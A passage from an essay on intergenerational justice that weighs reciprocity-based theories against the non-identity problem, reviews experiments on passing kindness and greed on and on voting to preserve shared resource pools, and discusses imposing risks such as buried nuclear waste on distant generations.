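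However, many of Reglitz's opponents already hold that every human being is entitled to that minimum, whatever practices she belongs to. This entitlement may be enough to explain why imposing the gravest risks is wrong. People poisoned by buried waste have lost something that any reasonable minimum should include, so even these opponents can condemn careless burial because of what people need, without appealing to reciprocity. The disagreement remains for milder dangers, such as a risk that later people will be comfortable but much poorer than they could have been.

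### Heyd's solidarity and Andina's vertical justice

Heyd agrees with Reglitz that reciprocity cannot connect us with remote generations, but he still ties distributive justice to reciprocity, and so concludes that justice can't connect us with them either. He takes a similar view of foreigners in *Justice and Solidarity*, where he says that charity and respect for human rights should extend far beyond home, but that justice "begins at home and ends there".

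One of his reasons is that a contract can't determine who its own parties are. The rate of saving that Rawls's parties choose will affect who is born later. If the contract has to be fair to everyone it covers, the parties must know whom it covers before they choose, but that depends on their choice. *A Value or an Obligation?* concludes that no contractarian method can determine whom principles of justice apply to.

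Heyd proposes solidarity with the future instead of justice. Gentile and Sacconi describe this as a weaker ideal, based on contingent forms of identification. A woman who sees later generations as continuing her country or profession will want to leave them something good. This probably explains why many people care about the future. But she might not identify with people in the distant future, and on Heyd's view she would then do them no injustice by ignoring them. Solidarity also seems better at explaining why people leave benefits to later generations than why they must not harm them.

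Heyd accepts that human rights extend beyond one's own country, which may give him a better answer to the poison case. If people in other countries have a right that we not endanger them, perhaps people in future centuries do too. He would then have to explain how a policy can violate the rights of people who would not have existed without it.

Unlike Heyd, Tiziana Andina wants to keep justice and drop reciprocity. In an article for E-International Relations, she argues that justice can't be a form of compensation when time separates the parties, and that one side's power over the other makes the problem worse. She therefore proposes "vertical justice" in *Revisiting Ontology to Reshape Transgenerational Justice* (Andina, 2026). She is concerned with actions whose effects extend over generations, where the people deciding and the people affected are unequal in what they know and what they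 can do.

Her solution is to think of a political community as one body that includes its past, present and future members, which she calls a transgenerational civitas. In Gentile and Sacconi's account of her model, past members still act through the laws and institutions they left, and present members make the decisions. Future members can't act, but they serve as a regulative ideal, a standard by which the living judge what they do. For example, a city council considering a landfill site that someone will have to guard for 300 years should ask whether it could defend the plan to the people who will guard it.

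Alessandro Ferrara has defended a principle of "vertical reciprocity" between generations of a democratic people. *Reciprocity, Boundaries, and Regression* objects that people who don't exist can't be parties to a reciprocal agreement, and that living people can take on obligations themselves but can't bind later people to reciprocate. Andina gives up reciprocity and doesn't require future citizens to agree to anything, so she avoids this objection.

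But her model helps more with whom to consider than with what to decide. Two councillors could think hard about the future guards and still disagree about whether to accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of a leak. Because she begins with a political community, she also has the same trouble as Hartley with foreigners downstream, who will never be members of it.

### What defenders of reciprocity can keep

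Defenders can reply to the disability test that reciprocity requires people to return only what they can. Gosseries himself states the general idea as a duty to make a return if one is able to. On this view, a disabled person who gives little breaks no rule, and neither does someone born in 2500 who gives us nothing.

The reply is correct that she has no duty to give more, but passing the test requires a reason why other people have a duty to her. Excusing her from giving more doesn't provide one, just as a bank that stops pursuing a bankrupt man for his debts doesn't thereby owe him another loan.

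Andrew Lister's *Justice as Fairness and Reciprocity* defends reciprocity more ambitiously, by trying to reconcile it with a subject-centred theory. In his view, duties of egalitarian justice are meant to create a valuable relationship in which people recognise one another as equals. He denies that these duties come from benefits already received. Reciprocity limits them because people need reasonable assurance that others who can comply will do so.

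Suppose ten people live beside a stream that floods unless somebody clears the banks, and one of them is bedridden. Each of the other nine can reasonably refuse to do her share unless the other eight do theirs. But none of them can make her work conditional on the bedridden man's help, and when they clear the banks they must protect his house too. Reciprocity determines what the nine may demand of one another, but not who deserves protection.

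Lister applies the idea to global justice. He thinks we have an unconditional duty to help establish just global institutions, but that no country has to share fairly on its own where they don't exist.

Lister's view would let governments make costly precautions for future people conditional on what other governments do, but not on anything that people in 2500 do. That seems sensible when most governments cooperate, but if most refuse, the duty of the remaining few might lapse, and people in 2500 would suffer for it even though they refused nothing. Lister could answer that his condition limits only duties to share fairly, and that a duty not to endanger people holds whatever others do, but that duty would then need a basis other than reciprocity.

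Both replies give up the original claim that duties of justice arise from contribution, and Lister does so openly. Gauthier could not accept this without conceding his central claim, but it is a much smaller concession for a follower of Rawls, because Rawls wrote in 1963 that we owe justice to those who are capable of a sense of justice, which people in 2500 presumably will be. The resulting view is close to Schmidtz's position that principles of reciprocity are at the core of a just society but that no single principle is more than one element of justice.

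### The non-identity problem

Reglitz and Buchanan base duties on the interests of the people who will benefit, so their accounts face the non-identity problem. Anyone who appeals to future people's interests has to say whose interests have suffered, which is surprisingly hard. Descending reciprocity largely avoids this problem by comparing inheritances instead of lives.

*Risking Future Generations* (Kumar 2018) uses an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A community must choose between two energy policies. Both are safe for at least three centuries, but one involves burying nuclear waste where there could be an earthquake in the distant future. The community chooses this Risky Policy because it will raise the standard of living somewhat over the next century. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation, which gives thousands of people born afterwards an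 incurable disease. They feel nothing until it kills them at about 40, and their lives are worth living.

The choice of energy policy affected who had children with whom, and after several centuries probably nobody alive would have existed under the other policy. So if the community had chosen the safe policy, Marta, one of the victims, would never have been born, and other people would have lived instead. Her 40 years are worth having, so the Risky Policy has not made her worse off. The same is true of every other victim. If an act can be wrong only when it makes someone worse off than she would have been without it, the community did nothing wrong, which almost nobody believes.

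One solution is to adopt an impersonal view, which doesn't require us to identify a victim. On this view, we should compare the two outcomes as a whole, and a future in which people live to 80 is better than one in which different people die at 40. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many theorists think a plausible ethics for future generations must be at least partly impersonal.

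People ordinarily give priority to what they owe one another over the general good. Kumar therefore thinks that if we owe duties to our contemporaries but owe duties about the future to nobody in particular, the living will have a ready argument for putting themselves first. Someone could say, for example, that a government mustn't pursue climate policies that put people out of work, because it owes something to the workers and nothing to anyone in 2500.

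### Kumar on risk to whoever will live

Kumar therefore tries to show that the Risky Policy wrongs Marta herself. He begins with a reckless driver who speeds past a parent teaching a child to ride a bicycle. The driver hits nobody, but Kumar believes the driver has wronged both parent and child by exposing them to a serious risk without good reason. If that is right, a person can be wronged without being harmed, so the Risky Policy may wrong Marta even though she is no worse off.

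Marta's existence depended on the policy, so Kumar has to explain how anyone could have put her at risk. He answers that a risk always applies to a person under some general description, given the evidence available at the time. For example, to estimate his own chance of going bald before 50, he would look at how many men of similar age and background do.

Kumar applies this to a couple whose doctor tells them to take a drug for six months before conceiving, because otherwise their child may have severe birth defects. They ignore the advice and have a healthy child. Tests might later show that this child never carried the dangerous mutation. Kumar still thinks the parents put their child at risk, because they knew the child only as "our future child". In the same way, the community put people in the further future at risk, and Marta turned out to be one of them.

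To decide whether the risk was justified, Kumar uses T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it could reasonably be rejected by someone. The test compares the objections people in different positions would have to each possible principle. Kumar gives an objection to a possible harm less weight the less likely the harm is. People in the further future have a very strong reason not to want to die at 40, while people alive now have a reason to want a somewhat higher standard of living. Unless the chance of an earthquake is tiny, the first reason is stronger, so a principle allowing the Risky Policy can reasonably be rejected.

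This account does not require people to exchange anything. Kumar describes a relationship of mutual recognition, but he compares it to the relationship between siblings, who are siblings regardless of what they have done for each other.

Parfit replied to arguments like this by imagining that his mother could have waited and had a different child with a longer life expectancy. If someone told him that she had violated his right to a longer life, he would waive the right, because he was glad to exist. Marta might feel the same. Kumar answers that being unable to regret a decision doesn't make it permissible. Marta should judge the community by what it knew when it chose, and it knew that it was putting people's lives at risk for a small gain. She can blame its members for caring so little about people in her position, even though she can't wholly wish that they had chosen differently.

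Kumar's argument is weakest where his description of future people omits something the community knew, which is that everyone alive after the earthquake would owe their existence to the Risky Policy. Because this fact applies to everyone, not just Marta, he can't exclude it merely for being too particular. He assumes that an interest in existing doesn't count. This assumption has some support, because the safe policy would also have brought into existence everyone who lived under it. Existence would then be an advantage of both policies, so it would give no reason to choose one over the other. A critic will object that this compares Marta with other people, when the original problem was to find something wrong with how the community treated *her*.

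Kumar also accepts that if nobody turned out to live in the further future, the Risky Policy would still have been wrong but would have wronged no one. His argument therefore covers dangers to people who will exist, but not the loss if a catastrophe prevents later people from existing.

His method also compares one person's reasons with another's and leaves out totals, so the number of people who share an objection doesn't matter. In Hansson's chemical factory example, the repairman has a much stronger objection than any one neighbour, so the manager should vent the gas, although more people will probably die. Many readers will find that fair to the repairman. But suppose a policy gives everyone in the further future a one-in-a-million chance of an early death. Each person's objection is equally weak whether the policy exposes a thousand people or ten billion, even though about 10,000 of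 the ten billion will die early.

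## Whether people pass on what they receive: models and experiments

Biologists, economists and psychologists have studied whether people who receive a benefit pass it on. Their work can show whether a chain of giving would last, but not whether anyone is obliged to continue it. If nobody in an experiment passed on a kindness, a follower of Becker could say they had all failed in their duty. But Becker values the habit of reciprocity for what it does for social life, and Rawls preferred reciprocity partly because he thought it came naturally to people, so both positions would be weaker if people rarely reciprocated.

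### The biologists' terms

Biologists usually reserve "indirect reciprocity" for help earned by reputation, which they also call downstream reciprocity. They call passing a kindness on to a new person upstream or generalised reciprocity. Each of the philosophers' models of giving between generations has a rough counterpart in biology.

| Reason for helping | Biologists' term | Closest generational model |
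|---|---|---|
| You helped me | Direct reciprocity | Double reciprocity |
| You helped someone else | Indirect or downstream reciprocity | Ascending reciprocity |
| Someone else helped me | Generalised or upstream reciprocity | Descending reciprocity |

Ascending reciprocity is a form of reputation-based reciprocity because the young support an old person who supported her own elders, as in the two-period pension model. People in 2500 have no reputation yet, so the large biological literature on reputation, which is mostly encouraging about cooperation, has little bearing on what the living will leave them. The work on generalised reciprocity is relevant, but it is less encouraging.

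### Why passing kindness on is hard to sustain

In 1989, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson analysed a model of people arranged in a ring, where A helps B, B helps C, and so on until the last person helps A. They found such rings fragile, because help returns so indirectly that one person can easily break the ring.

The incentive to help fades quickly as the ring grows. Suppose a helper gives up 1, the person helped gains 3, and each person who receives help has a 90 per cent chance of passing it on. In a ring of four, three other people must pass A's help on before it returns to her. The probability of that is 0.9³, or 73 per cent, so her expected return is about 2.2, and she would help even if she were selfish. In a ring of twelve, eleven others must pass it on, and her expected return falls to 0.94, which is less than she gave up, so a selfish person would not help.

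Generalised reciprocity tends to do badly in the models, even though they give it a better chance than it would have between distant generations, where what one generation passes on never returns to it.

In 2007, Martin Nowak and Sebastien Roch suggested that generalised reciprocity might survive with support from direct reciprocity, for instance among individuals who interact mainly with their neighbours. Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi tested this idea in *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (2024) by letting all three kinds of reciprocity compete. In their model, people meet in random pairs, and each can give up an amount c so that the other gains a larger amount b. Each person regards every other person as good or bad, and helps only those she regards as good. A direct reciprocator judges people by how they treated her. An indirect reciprocator relies on reputation,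 judging people by how they treated others. A generalised reciprocator decides how to treat her next partner based on how her last partner behaved.

Any of the three can sustain full cooperation if the same people meet often enough, but they differ greatly in how much forgiveness they can afford. Let q be the probability of treating someone as good after a bad experience, and n the number of people in the population. If the game goes on indefinitely, the formulas that Pal and colleagues derive simplify to these limits:

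direct reciprocity: q ≤ (b − c)/b

generalised reciprocity: q ≤ (b − c)/(b + c(n − 2))

In a population of 50, with b = 5 and c = 1, direct reciprocators can forgive up to 80 per cent of bad treatment without making cheating profitable. Generalised reciprocators can forgive only about 7.5 per cent, and in a population of 1,000 their limit falls to 0.4 per cent.

The difference arises because a direct reciprocator retaliates against the cheat, whereas a generalised reciprocator mistreats whoever she meets next. The cheat then loses only if the mistreatment eventually reaches him. To deter him, nearly everyone has to pass on nearly every injury to innocent people. Even if that worked, few moralists would recommend it as a way to keep people generous.

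Pal and colleagues also ran simulations in which people copied more successful strategies and occasionally tried new ones. When generalised reciprocity was the only kind available, defection took over. Under most conditions, people cooperated less when they could choose among all three kinds than when they could use only direct reciprocity or reputation.

Generalised reciprocity undermined cooperation in two stages. When everyone cooperates, people who pass kindness on do exactly as well as people who return it, so passing it on can spread by chance. Defectors can then take over because the population does not single them out, and cooperation seldom returns. Cooperation was stable when people tried new strategies fairly often, at random in about one update out of ten, but direct reciprocity sustained it in that case.

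This contradicts Nowak and Roch's result. Pal and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how the two models represent direct reciprocity. In Nowak and Roch's model, direct reciprocity occurs only after someone has received help, so it works more like a reward. Other models are also more favourable to generalised reciprocity. In *Cooperation among non-relatives evolves by state-dependent generalized reciprocity*, Barta, McNamara and colleagues (2010) found that passing help on can evolve among unrelated individuals if each one's readiness to help depends on its own state. The results seem to depend a good deal on such details, so it would be rash to conclude from any one model that generalised reciprocity cannot last.

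These models test whether passing kindness on would benefit the people who do it. Pal and colleagues accept that people sometimes pass kindness on, and suggest that the motive may be something like empathy rather than material gain. That would be consistent with Becker's view, since he never claimed that his virtue brought material gain. It also means that studies of how people actually behave are needed.

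### Greed and generosity

The psychologist Kimberly Wade-Benzoni argued in 2002 that people follow a golden rule over time, treating their successors as their predecessors treated them. If so, they should pass on bad treatment as well as good. *Paying It Forward* (Gray, Ward and Norton, 2014) compared how people pass on each.

The first experiment involved 100 people recruited at subway stations and tourist spots in a city in the north-eastern United States. Most opened an envelope that a stranger had supposedly left for them after dividing $6. It held nothing, $3 or all $6. Each then received another $6 to divide with a different stranger. A comparison group divided $6 without first receiving an envelope.

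People who had found $3 from a stranger, an equal split, passed on about $3. Those who had found nothing gave $1.36 on average, less than the comparison group. Those who had found $6 gave $3.71, which was more than the comparison group gave but not significantly more than people gave after an equal split.

Later experiments replaced money with pleasant and unpleasant tasks to check whether people had given more simply because they had more money. The pleasant tasks included rating jokes, and the unpleasant ones required circling the vowels in dense foreign text.

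| What people divided | Participants | Average passed on after greed | Average passed on after generosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 100 | $1.36 | $3.71 |
| $6, after a die roll for a further $6 | 100 | $1.81 | $2.98 |
| Two pleasant and two unpleasant tasks | 60 | 0.50 pleasant tasks | 0.86 pleasant tasks |
| Four pleasant and four unpleasant tasks | 96 | 1.04 pleasant tasks | 1.92 pleasant tasks |

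Winning $6 on the die made no significant difference to how much people gave, but the stranger's behaviour did. This suggests they were responding to how someone had treated them and not just to how much money they had.

Gray and colleagues conclude that people pass on greed more than generosity, because what they gave after greed was closer to what they had received. This measure is slightly biased against generosity, because a person can match a greedy stranger by keeping all the money, which she might have wanted to do anyway, but has to give all of it away to match a generous one. A better test is how much each kind of treatment changed what people would otherwise have given. By that standard, both greed and generosity had an effect in the first experiment. In the experiment with eight tasks, greed made people significantly less generous than the comparison group, but neither equal nor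 generous treatment made them significantly more generous. These results still support the conclusion that people pass on greed more, but less strongly than the original comparison does.

Mood seems to explain part of why people pass greed on. People who had received the greedy split of tasks rated their negative feelings at 1.78 on a five-point scale, against 1.15 after an equal split and 1.19 after a generous one. Positive feelings did not differ significantly between the groups. In the last experiment, Gray and colleagues found that improving people's mood disrupted the tendency to pass greed on.

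People who had received everything passed on only about half, as the table shows, which falls short of the standard of descending reciprocity. But an equal split is an obvious choice when two strangers divide $6, and there is no obvious way to halve an inherited forest or legal system. The participants also spent only a few minutes deciding about a few dollars, and the recipients were not their children.

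### Gratitude to people who were not thinking of us

A person can be grateful without passing anything on. *How Does the Effort Spent to Hold a Door Affect Verbal Thanks* reports a field study in which people thanked a stranger more often when he made more effort to hold a door for them. His extra effort did not make them more likely to agree when someone else then asked them to take a survey. Generosity towards a third person may require a larger favour than holding a door.

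People also care why their benefactor helped. *Revisiting the effects of helper intentions on gratitude and indebtedness*, a 2025 replication of an earlier study, includes an experiment with 505 people. Those who considered a helper with kind motives rated their inclination to reciprocate at 6.44 out of 7, and those who considered a helper with selfish motives rated it at 5.76. The experiment covered only repaying the helper, so motives may not matter equally when people pass a favour on. If they do, gratitude towards earlier generations has a weak basis, since most of the people who built the railways, for example, wanted wages, profits or faster travel.

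Stories about long chains of kindness also call for caution because some people are generous whatever has happened to them, and several may follow one another in a chain by chance. Umetani, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023), in *Individuals reciprocate negative actions revealing negative upstream reciprocity*, cite experimental work in which chains of helping were no more common than such coincidences would produce.

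### When someone takes from you

Umetani and colleagues studied taking instead of giving. They recruited 594 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site, and 437 gave valid answers. Each participant began with 100 yen and learned that another player had taken all of it, half of it or none. The participant could then take any amount from a third player, who could not respond. The researchers told some participants that the first player had chosen deliberately, and others that something like a roulette wheel had forced the choice.

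On average, people took about as much from the third player as they had lost, whether or not the first player had chosen to take it from them. This makes their behaviour look more like recovering a loss than like anger. A generation that inherited too little might treat its successors the same way, even if bad harvests were to blame rather than its parents.

In the same experiment, people from whom nobody had taken anything took significantly less from the third player, so they passed on restraint too. Umetani and colleagues contrast this with the weak effect of generosity in the American experiments, and suggest that people hesitate to take because taking looks bad. Their experiment had no group that gave money, so the contrast also reflects differences in country, stakes and procedure.

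On this evidence, people pass on harm at least as readily as benefit, and probably more readily than exceptional generosity. They also seem to pass on fair treatment and restraint reasonably well, so not every chain gets worse, but one bad link does more damage than one unusually good link can repair. The harms in these experiments were certain and visible, such as a loss of 100 yen, whereas people can leave a risk to their successors without anyone feeling a loss for centuries.

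### A resource pool handed from group to group

*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) introduced a game closer to the problem of conserving an inheritance. Five people share a pool of 100 units, and each may take between 0 and 20. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills for the next group of five. If they take more, every later group gets nothing. After each group there is an 80 per cent chance that another will follow. Later groups cannot reward or punish earlier ones.

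The researchers started 20 pools and let people choose for themselves how much to take. Most participants (68 per cent) took no more than a fair share of 10 units. Yet only four of the 18 games that continued to a second group still had a full pool at that point. Two had a full pool in the third group, and none did in the fourth.

They then started another 20 pools with a different rule. Each person proposed an amount, and everyone received the median, or middle, of the five proposals. Groups preserved all 20 pools for as long as the games lasted.

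Voting worked because most people were willing to hold back and the rule stopped a minority from undoing their efforts. It gave selfish people no reason to conserve, since they would never benefit from the refilled pool. Suppose that in a group of five, cooperators always take 10 units and everyone else takes 20. Without a vote, even one person taking 20 brings the total to at least 60 and empties the pool, so all five must be cooperators. If 68 per cent of people are cooperators, this is true of about 15 per cent of random groups. With a vote, the group needs at least three cooperators, which is true of about 81 per cent.

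People were also more likely to cooperate when they could vote. The proportion of cooperators rose to 88 per cent, which would give 99 per cent of groups a cooperative majority. Hauser and colleagues think that many people are conditional cooperators, who will make a sacrifice for later groups if they can be sure that the others in their own group will too. Andrew Lister thinks reciprocity entitles people to ask for this kind of assurance. However, the assurance is between contemporaries and does not depend on what an earlier group did or a later one might do.

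The vote worked well only when it bound everybody. When it bound only three of the five people in each group, many pools collapsed. In simulations that drew repeatedly on participants' real choices, 84 per cent of pools lasted 15 generations when the vote bound everybody, compared with 1.5 per cent when it bound only three people. Pools also survived less often when preserving them required more restraint. Each 10-unit reduction in the amount a group could safely take lowered the chance of preserving the pool by about 15 percentage points.

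### The same game with an uncertain limit

Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023), in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, repeated the game online with 415 decision-makers. One of the three had also worked on the original, so the replication isn't independent. A group could now take only 40 units without emptying the pool, and some groups knew only that the limit was between 30 and 50.

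| | Groups that preserved the pool without voting | With voting |
|---|---|---|
| Known limit | 16.7% | 87.5% |
| Uncertain limit | 23.1% | 84.6% |

Voting helped in both cases, and uncertainty made no statistically significant difference. But the experiment had only 83 groups, and in larger simulations based on the same choices, uncertainty reduced the success rate with and without voting.

Balmford and colleagues also simulated applying the median rule to the choices people made without a vote. With a known limit, this raised the simulated success rate only from 19 to 33 per cent, while real voting raised it to 90 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from people choosing differently because they knew there would be a vote. With an uncertain limit, the rule alone raised the rate from 8 to 56 per cent, and real voting raised it to 78 per cent.

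One incidental result bears directly on descending reciprocity. People in the first group knew that nobody had come before them, while people in later groups knew that their predecessors had left the pool full. If gratitude for this restraint had much influence, the later groups should have taken less than the first. Balmford and colleagues found no significant relation between people's choices and their generation, though they did not design the experiment to detect gratitude and might have missed a small effect. Someone who emptied a pool that earlier groups had preserved would be the free-rider Gosseries describes, but concern about free-riding in this way doesn't seem to have influenced these participants much.

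### What kind of rule works

Some rules do worse than a binding vote. In *Cooperation and norm enforcement differ strongly across adult generations*, Praxmarer, Rockenbach and Sutter (2024) had 180 people in Innsbruck play a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. Some were students averaging 22 years old, and others were older people averaging 67. An observer from either age group could give up 20 points to take 50 from a player.

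The older players cooperated 61 per cent of the time and the students 30 per cent. Older observers punished 51 per cent of defections by people their own age, while student observers punished 11 per cent of defections by other students. Yet the threat of punishment hardly changed how much either group cooperated. Students watched by an older person cooperated about as rarely as students watched by another student.

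The penalties may have been too small. Older observers punished students' defections 35 per cent of the time, so a student who defected could expect to lose 17.5 points, in a game where two defectors earned 125 each. The median vote doesn't rely on penalties, because under it nobody can take more than the group has agreed to.

Designing a real parliament is harder than designing a vote among five people. Hauser and colleagues found that, among 128 countries, more democratic countries had more sustainable energy policies, even after adjusting for income, inequality and several other differences, but this correlation can't establish that voting was the cause. Balmford and colleagues note that cooperation can fall when people elect representatives to decide the amount instead of voting on it themselves.

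Rules still worked better than gratitude in these experiments. Receiving generosity from a stranger made people about as generous as receiving fair treatment did, while a binding vote changed the outcome from almost certain failure to almost certain success. But the vote protected later groups only because most voters already wanted to leave them something. If three of the five voters had each proposed taking 20 units, the vote could have emptied the pool.

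## Imposing risk on later generations: nuclear waste and AI

Generations pass on dangers as well as benefits. Unlike a smaller inheritance, a danger may never harm anyone. People alive in 2026 cannot know whether the nuclear waste they bury will poison anyone in 2500, or whether the AI systems they build will make their descendants rich, ruin them, or prevent them from being born.

### Passing on the risks we bore

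It is acceptable for drivers to endanger one another because they all do it and all benefit. Someone might extend this argument to generations, since each has lived with dangers left by earlier ones. People alive today inherited nuclear weapons and asbestos in schools without being asked, so it may seem fair for them to leave some dangers of their own.

This doesn't work, because the chain is open. In Hansson's example, Anna bears a risk for Bo and Bo bears one for Anna. But suppose generation A endangers B, B endangers C, and C endangers D. C imposes no risk on B that could offset the one B imposes on C. If B has a complaint, it is against A, and it doesn't entitle B to endanger C, just as a tenant whose neighbour kept him awake for years doesn't acquire a right to keep somebody else awake when he moves.

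The risks can also accumulate. Suppose every generation buries one store of waste, and each store has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking during any later generation's lifetime. The first generation to inherit waste faces a 0.1 per cent chance of a leak, but the tenth faces a chance of about 1 per cent because it inherits ten stores.

A better defence is that each generation gains from the risks its predecessors took. Early railways killed passengers, but people today are better off because somebody built them. On this defence, however, the gain justifies the risk, as in Hansson's final criterion, and it does not matter whether the people imposing the risk once bore a similar one. If bearing a risk did earn people the right to impose one, people in a valley who inherited a leaking nuclear waste store would be entitled to leave their children more contamination than people in a valley who inherited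 clean water.

A duty not to endanger people may not require any exchange with them. Marc Davidson (2012), in *Intergenerational justice: how reasonable man discounts climate damage*, accepts that a country may exclude foreigners and future people from its social security because they don't contribute to it. But he argues that the right not to be harmed has never depended on cooperation. International agreements already make states responsible for pollution that crosses their borders, and he sees no reason to limit the duty to the present generation.

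Davidson also considers the view that endangering later people only amounts to leaving them a smaller gift. If your great-grandparents squandered the family fortune, they may have behaved badly, but it is hard to say that they violated your rights. He replies that climate change damages things that later people produce by their own labour and that their ancestors never owned. Similarly, a nuclear waste leak in 2500 could poison crops that people had grown themselves. Descending reciprocity has trouble explaining why this is wrong, because its rule concerns only the size of the inheritance, which never included those crops.

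### What "at least as much" means for a gamble

Gosseries's substantive maxim, K(t+1) ≥ K(t), is easy to apply when a generation knows what it will leave. He doesn't explain how to apply it to a gamble, so the three readings below are possible interpretations, not his own. The figures are invented.

Suppose a generation inherits 100 units of capital and a 99.9 per cent chance that the succession of generations will survive its lifetime. It could pass these on unchanged. Or it could adopt a technology that would raise the capital to 300 units but reduce the chance of survival to 90 per cent. If the end of the succession counts as leaving nothing, the expected capital is:

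without the technology: 0.999 × 100 = 99.9

with the technology: 0.9 × 300 = 270

| Reading of "at least as much" | What the generation must do | Is the gamble allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Leave at least 99.9 units on average | Yes |
| Near-certainty of no loss | Have, say, a 99% chance of leaving at least 100 units | No |
| No decline in security | Leave at least a 99.9% chance of survival, as well as 100 units | No |

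The expected-value reading would allow this gamble even if the chance of survival were only 34 per cent. It would also allow every later generation to repeat the gamble. If ten generations in a row tripled their capital at a 10 per cent risk, the expected inheritance would rise to about two million units, but the chance that anyone would be alive to receive it would be only 35 per cent.

This seems a poor way to repay a debt. If a woman inherits her grandmother's house and loses it in a bet at good odds, she has not passed it on to her children, whatever the bet's expected value was.

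Requiring near-certainty of no loss rules out the bet, but 99 per cent is no more principled a threshold than 98. With a 99 per cent threshold, a generation that inherits a 0.1 per cent risk could also raise it to 1 per cent without breaking the rule. If a hundred generations each ran a 1 per cent risk, the chance of surviving all of them would be 37 per cent, compared with 90 per cent if each ran a 0.1 per cent risk. The rule also applies regardless of the size of the loss, so a 2 per cent chance of leaving 99 units breaks it just as a 2 per cent chance of leaving none does.

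The security reading treats safety as one of the things people inherit. It fits the idea of making a return more closely than the other two readings do. People who grow up in a secure world benefit from its security, so if they leave behind a richer but more dangerous world, they haven't clearly passed on "at least as much" as they received.

Taken strictly, though, this reading would forbid reducing the chance of survival from 99.9 to 99.89 per cent even to end most disease. Like descending reciprocity generally, it also makes each generation's duty depend on how its predecessors behaved. Under this reading, a generation that inherits only a 90 per cent chance of survival does nothing wrong by passing on the same chance, but after ten such generations the succession will probably have ended. Anyone who thinks these generations should do better, or that ending disease justifies an exception,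 needs a reason other than repaying what they received.

### A chain of obligation for nuclear waste

Radioactive waste has forced governments to decide what to leave to later generations. In a chapter of Placani and Broadhead's *Risk and Responsibility in Context* (2024), Céline Kermisch and Christophe Depaus explain that the most dangerous kinds remain harmful for tens or hundreds of thousands of years, perhaps a million. *A Future Design Approach to Nuclear Waste Repository Siting* estimates that a decision about where to bury this waste will affect about 5,000 generations over 100,000 years.

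In the 1990s, the US Department of Energy had to clean up after decades of making nuclear weapons and could not afford to do everything at once. It asked the National Academy of Public Administration, a body that Congress chartered to improve government, how to weigh risks to the next few generations against risks to people 500 or 1,000 years in the future. An Academy panel set out four principles in *Deciding for the Future* (1997), including one it called the "chain of obligation".

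Under this principle, each generation's main duty is to provide for the living and the next generations. Because "near-term concrete hazards have priority over long-term hypothetical hazards", a known danger to cleanup workers can count for more than the possibility that somebody stumbles on the waste many generations later. The living must also give their successors the skills, resources and opportunities to cope with the problems they inherit. Those successors must do the same for the people after them, and reconsider earlier decisions in the light of their own knowledge and values. The panel calls this the "rolling present".

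The panel's chain differs from descending reciprocity because the living do not have these duties in return for anything. It is a way to look after people who are too far in the future to help directly. One advantage is that nobody in 1997 had to guess what people in 2500 would want.

The panel admitted that the chain of obligation tends to ignore "time bombs", risks that spare the next few generations but harm later ones. It therefore said that nobody should use the chain without the other principles, especially the precautionary principle. That principle opposes actions that pose a realistic threat of catastrophe or irreversible harm unless a compelling need outweighs the threat.

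The panel's example was a tank of liquid waste that exploded near Chelyabinsk in Russia in 1957. The explosion contaminated more than 1,000 square kilometres, and about 10,000 people had to leave. The panel said that any plausible threat of a similar explosion, even in the far future, should count heavily against keeping such waste in tanks near the surface, although this might cost much less than solidifying it and burying it deep underground.

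The panel's simple ranking of risks still places the distant future low. A high risk to both present and future people comes first, followed by a high risk to present people alone and then a high risk to future people alone. In *Equity in Waste Management Decisions*, Kadak, who had been a member of the panel, regretted that the Department was not using the panel's advice.

### The case for burying it

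The rolling present depends on every generation doing its part. Suppose that waste needs guarding, and that each generation has a 99 per cent chance of handing on the money and knowledge to guard it. The arrangement would have a 90 per cent chance of lasting 300 years, or ten generations of 30 years each, but a chance of under 4 per cent of lasting 10,000 years.

Deep geological disposal is meant to make guarding the waste unnecessary. Engineers seal the waste in long-lasting containers and place them several hundred metres down in stable rock. Building and filling a repository takes about a century. After that, the containers and the rock should keep people safe "without the need for continued human intervention" (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2008). Specialists call this passive safety.

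Kermisch and Depaus report that the ethical case for disposal relies mainly on two principles that the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted in 1995. Under the first, future people should not face greater effects on their health than people today find acceptable for themselves. Under the second, future people should not bear undue burdens, because those who benefit from nuclear power should deal with its waste. An international limit allows a repository to expose a person to up to 0.3 millisieverts of radiation a year, about an eighth of the average dose from natural sources.

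Neither principle depends on what the living inherited. The demand for equal protection resembles the security reading of "at least as much", but its standard is the risks that people accept today. The method also avoids relying on a chain, because a working repository will protect the townspeople of 2500 even if every generation in between forgets about them.

Equal protection may still be unfair. Kermisch and Depaus mention doubts about whether the living may impose even the same risk on future people, since the living had the benefit of the electricity. A woman in 2026 may accept a small dose of radiation partly because she wants electricity. Someone living over the repository in the year 12,000 would bear the same dose, perhaps without any advantage that can be traced back to that electricity. If she had no such advantage, her exposure would fail Hansson's criterion even though the Atomic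 Energy Agency's principle allows it.

How much the living should spend on safety depends heavily on how they value harms in the distant future. Davidson applies a test from the American judge Learned Hand, who held that someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution that would cost less than the injury multiplied by its probability. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance of a leak in the year 2500 that would do £5 billion of damage. By Hand's test, the living should be willing to spend up to £5 million to prevent it, but only about £4 if they discount the future at 3 per cent a year.

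The National Academy of Public Administration concluded from such figures that discounting was no guide to the far future, since it can reduce the value of the entire Earth to almost nothing within several hundred years. Davidson rejects discounting harms to future people either because the harms are remote or because those people will probably be richer.

### Objections to burying and forgetting

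Some critics think the official bodies don't follow their own principles. *Ethical Theory Versus Unethical Practice* argues that the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Commission on Radiological Protection promise every generation equitable protection but support practices that discriminate against later ones. *Ontario's proposed nuclear waste repository poses millennia-long ethical questions* reports a similar complaint that the case for a Canadian repository puts near-term jobs and investment ahead of possible harm in the distant future.

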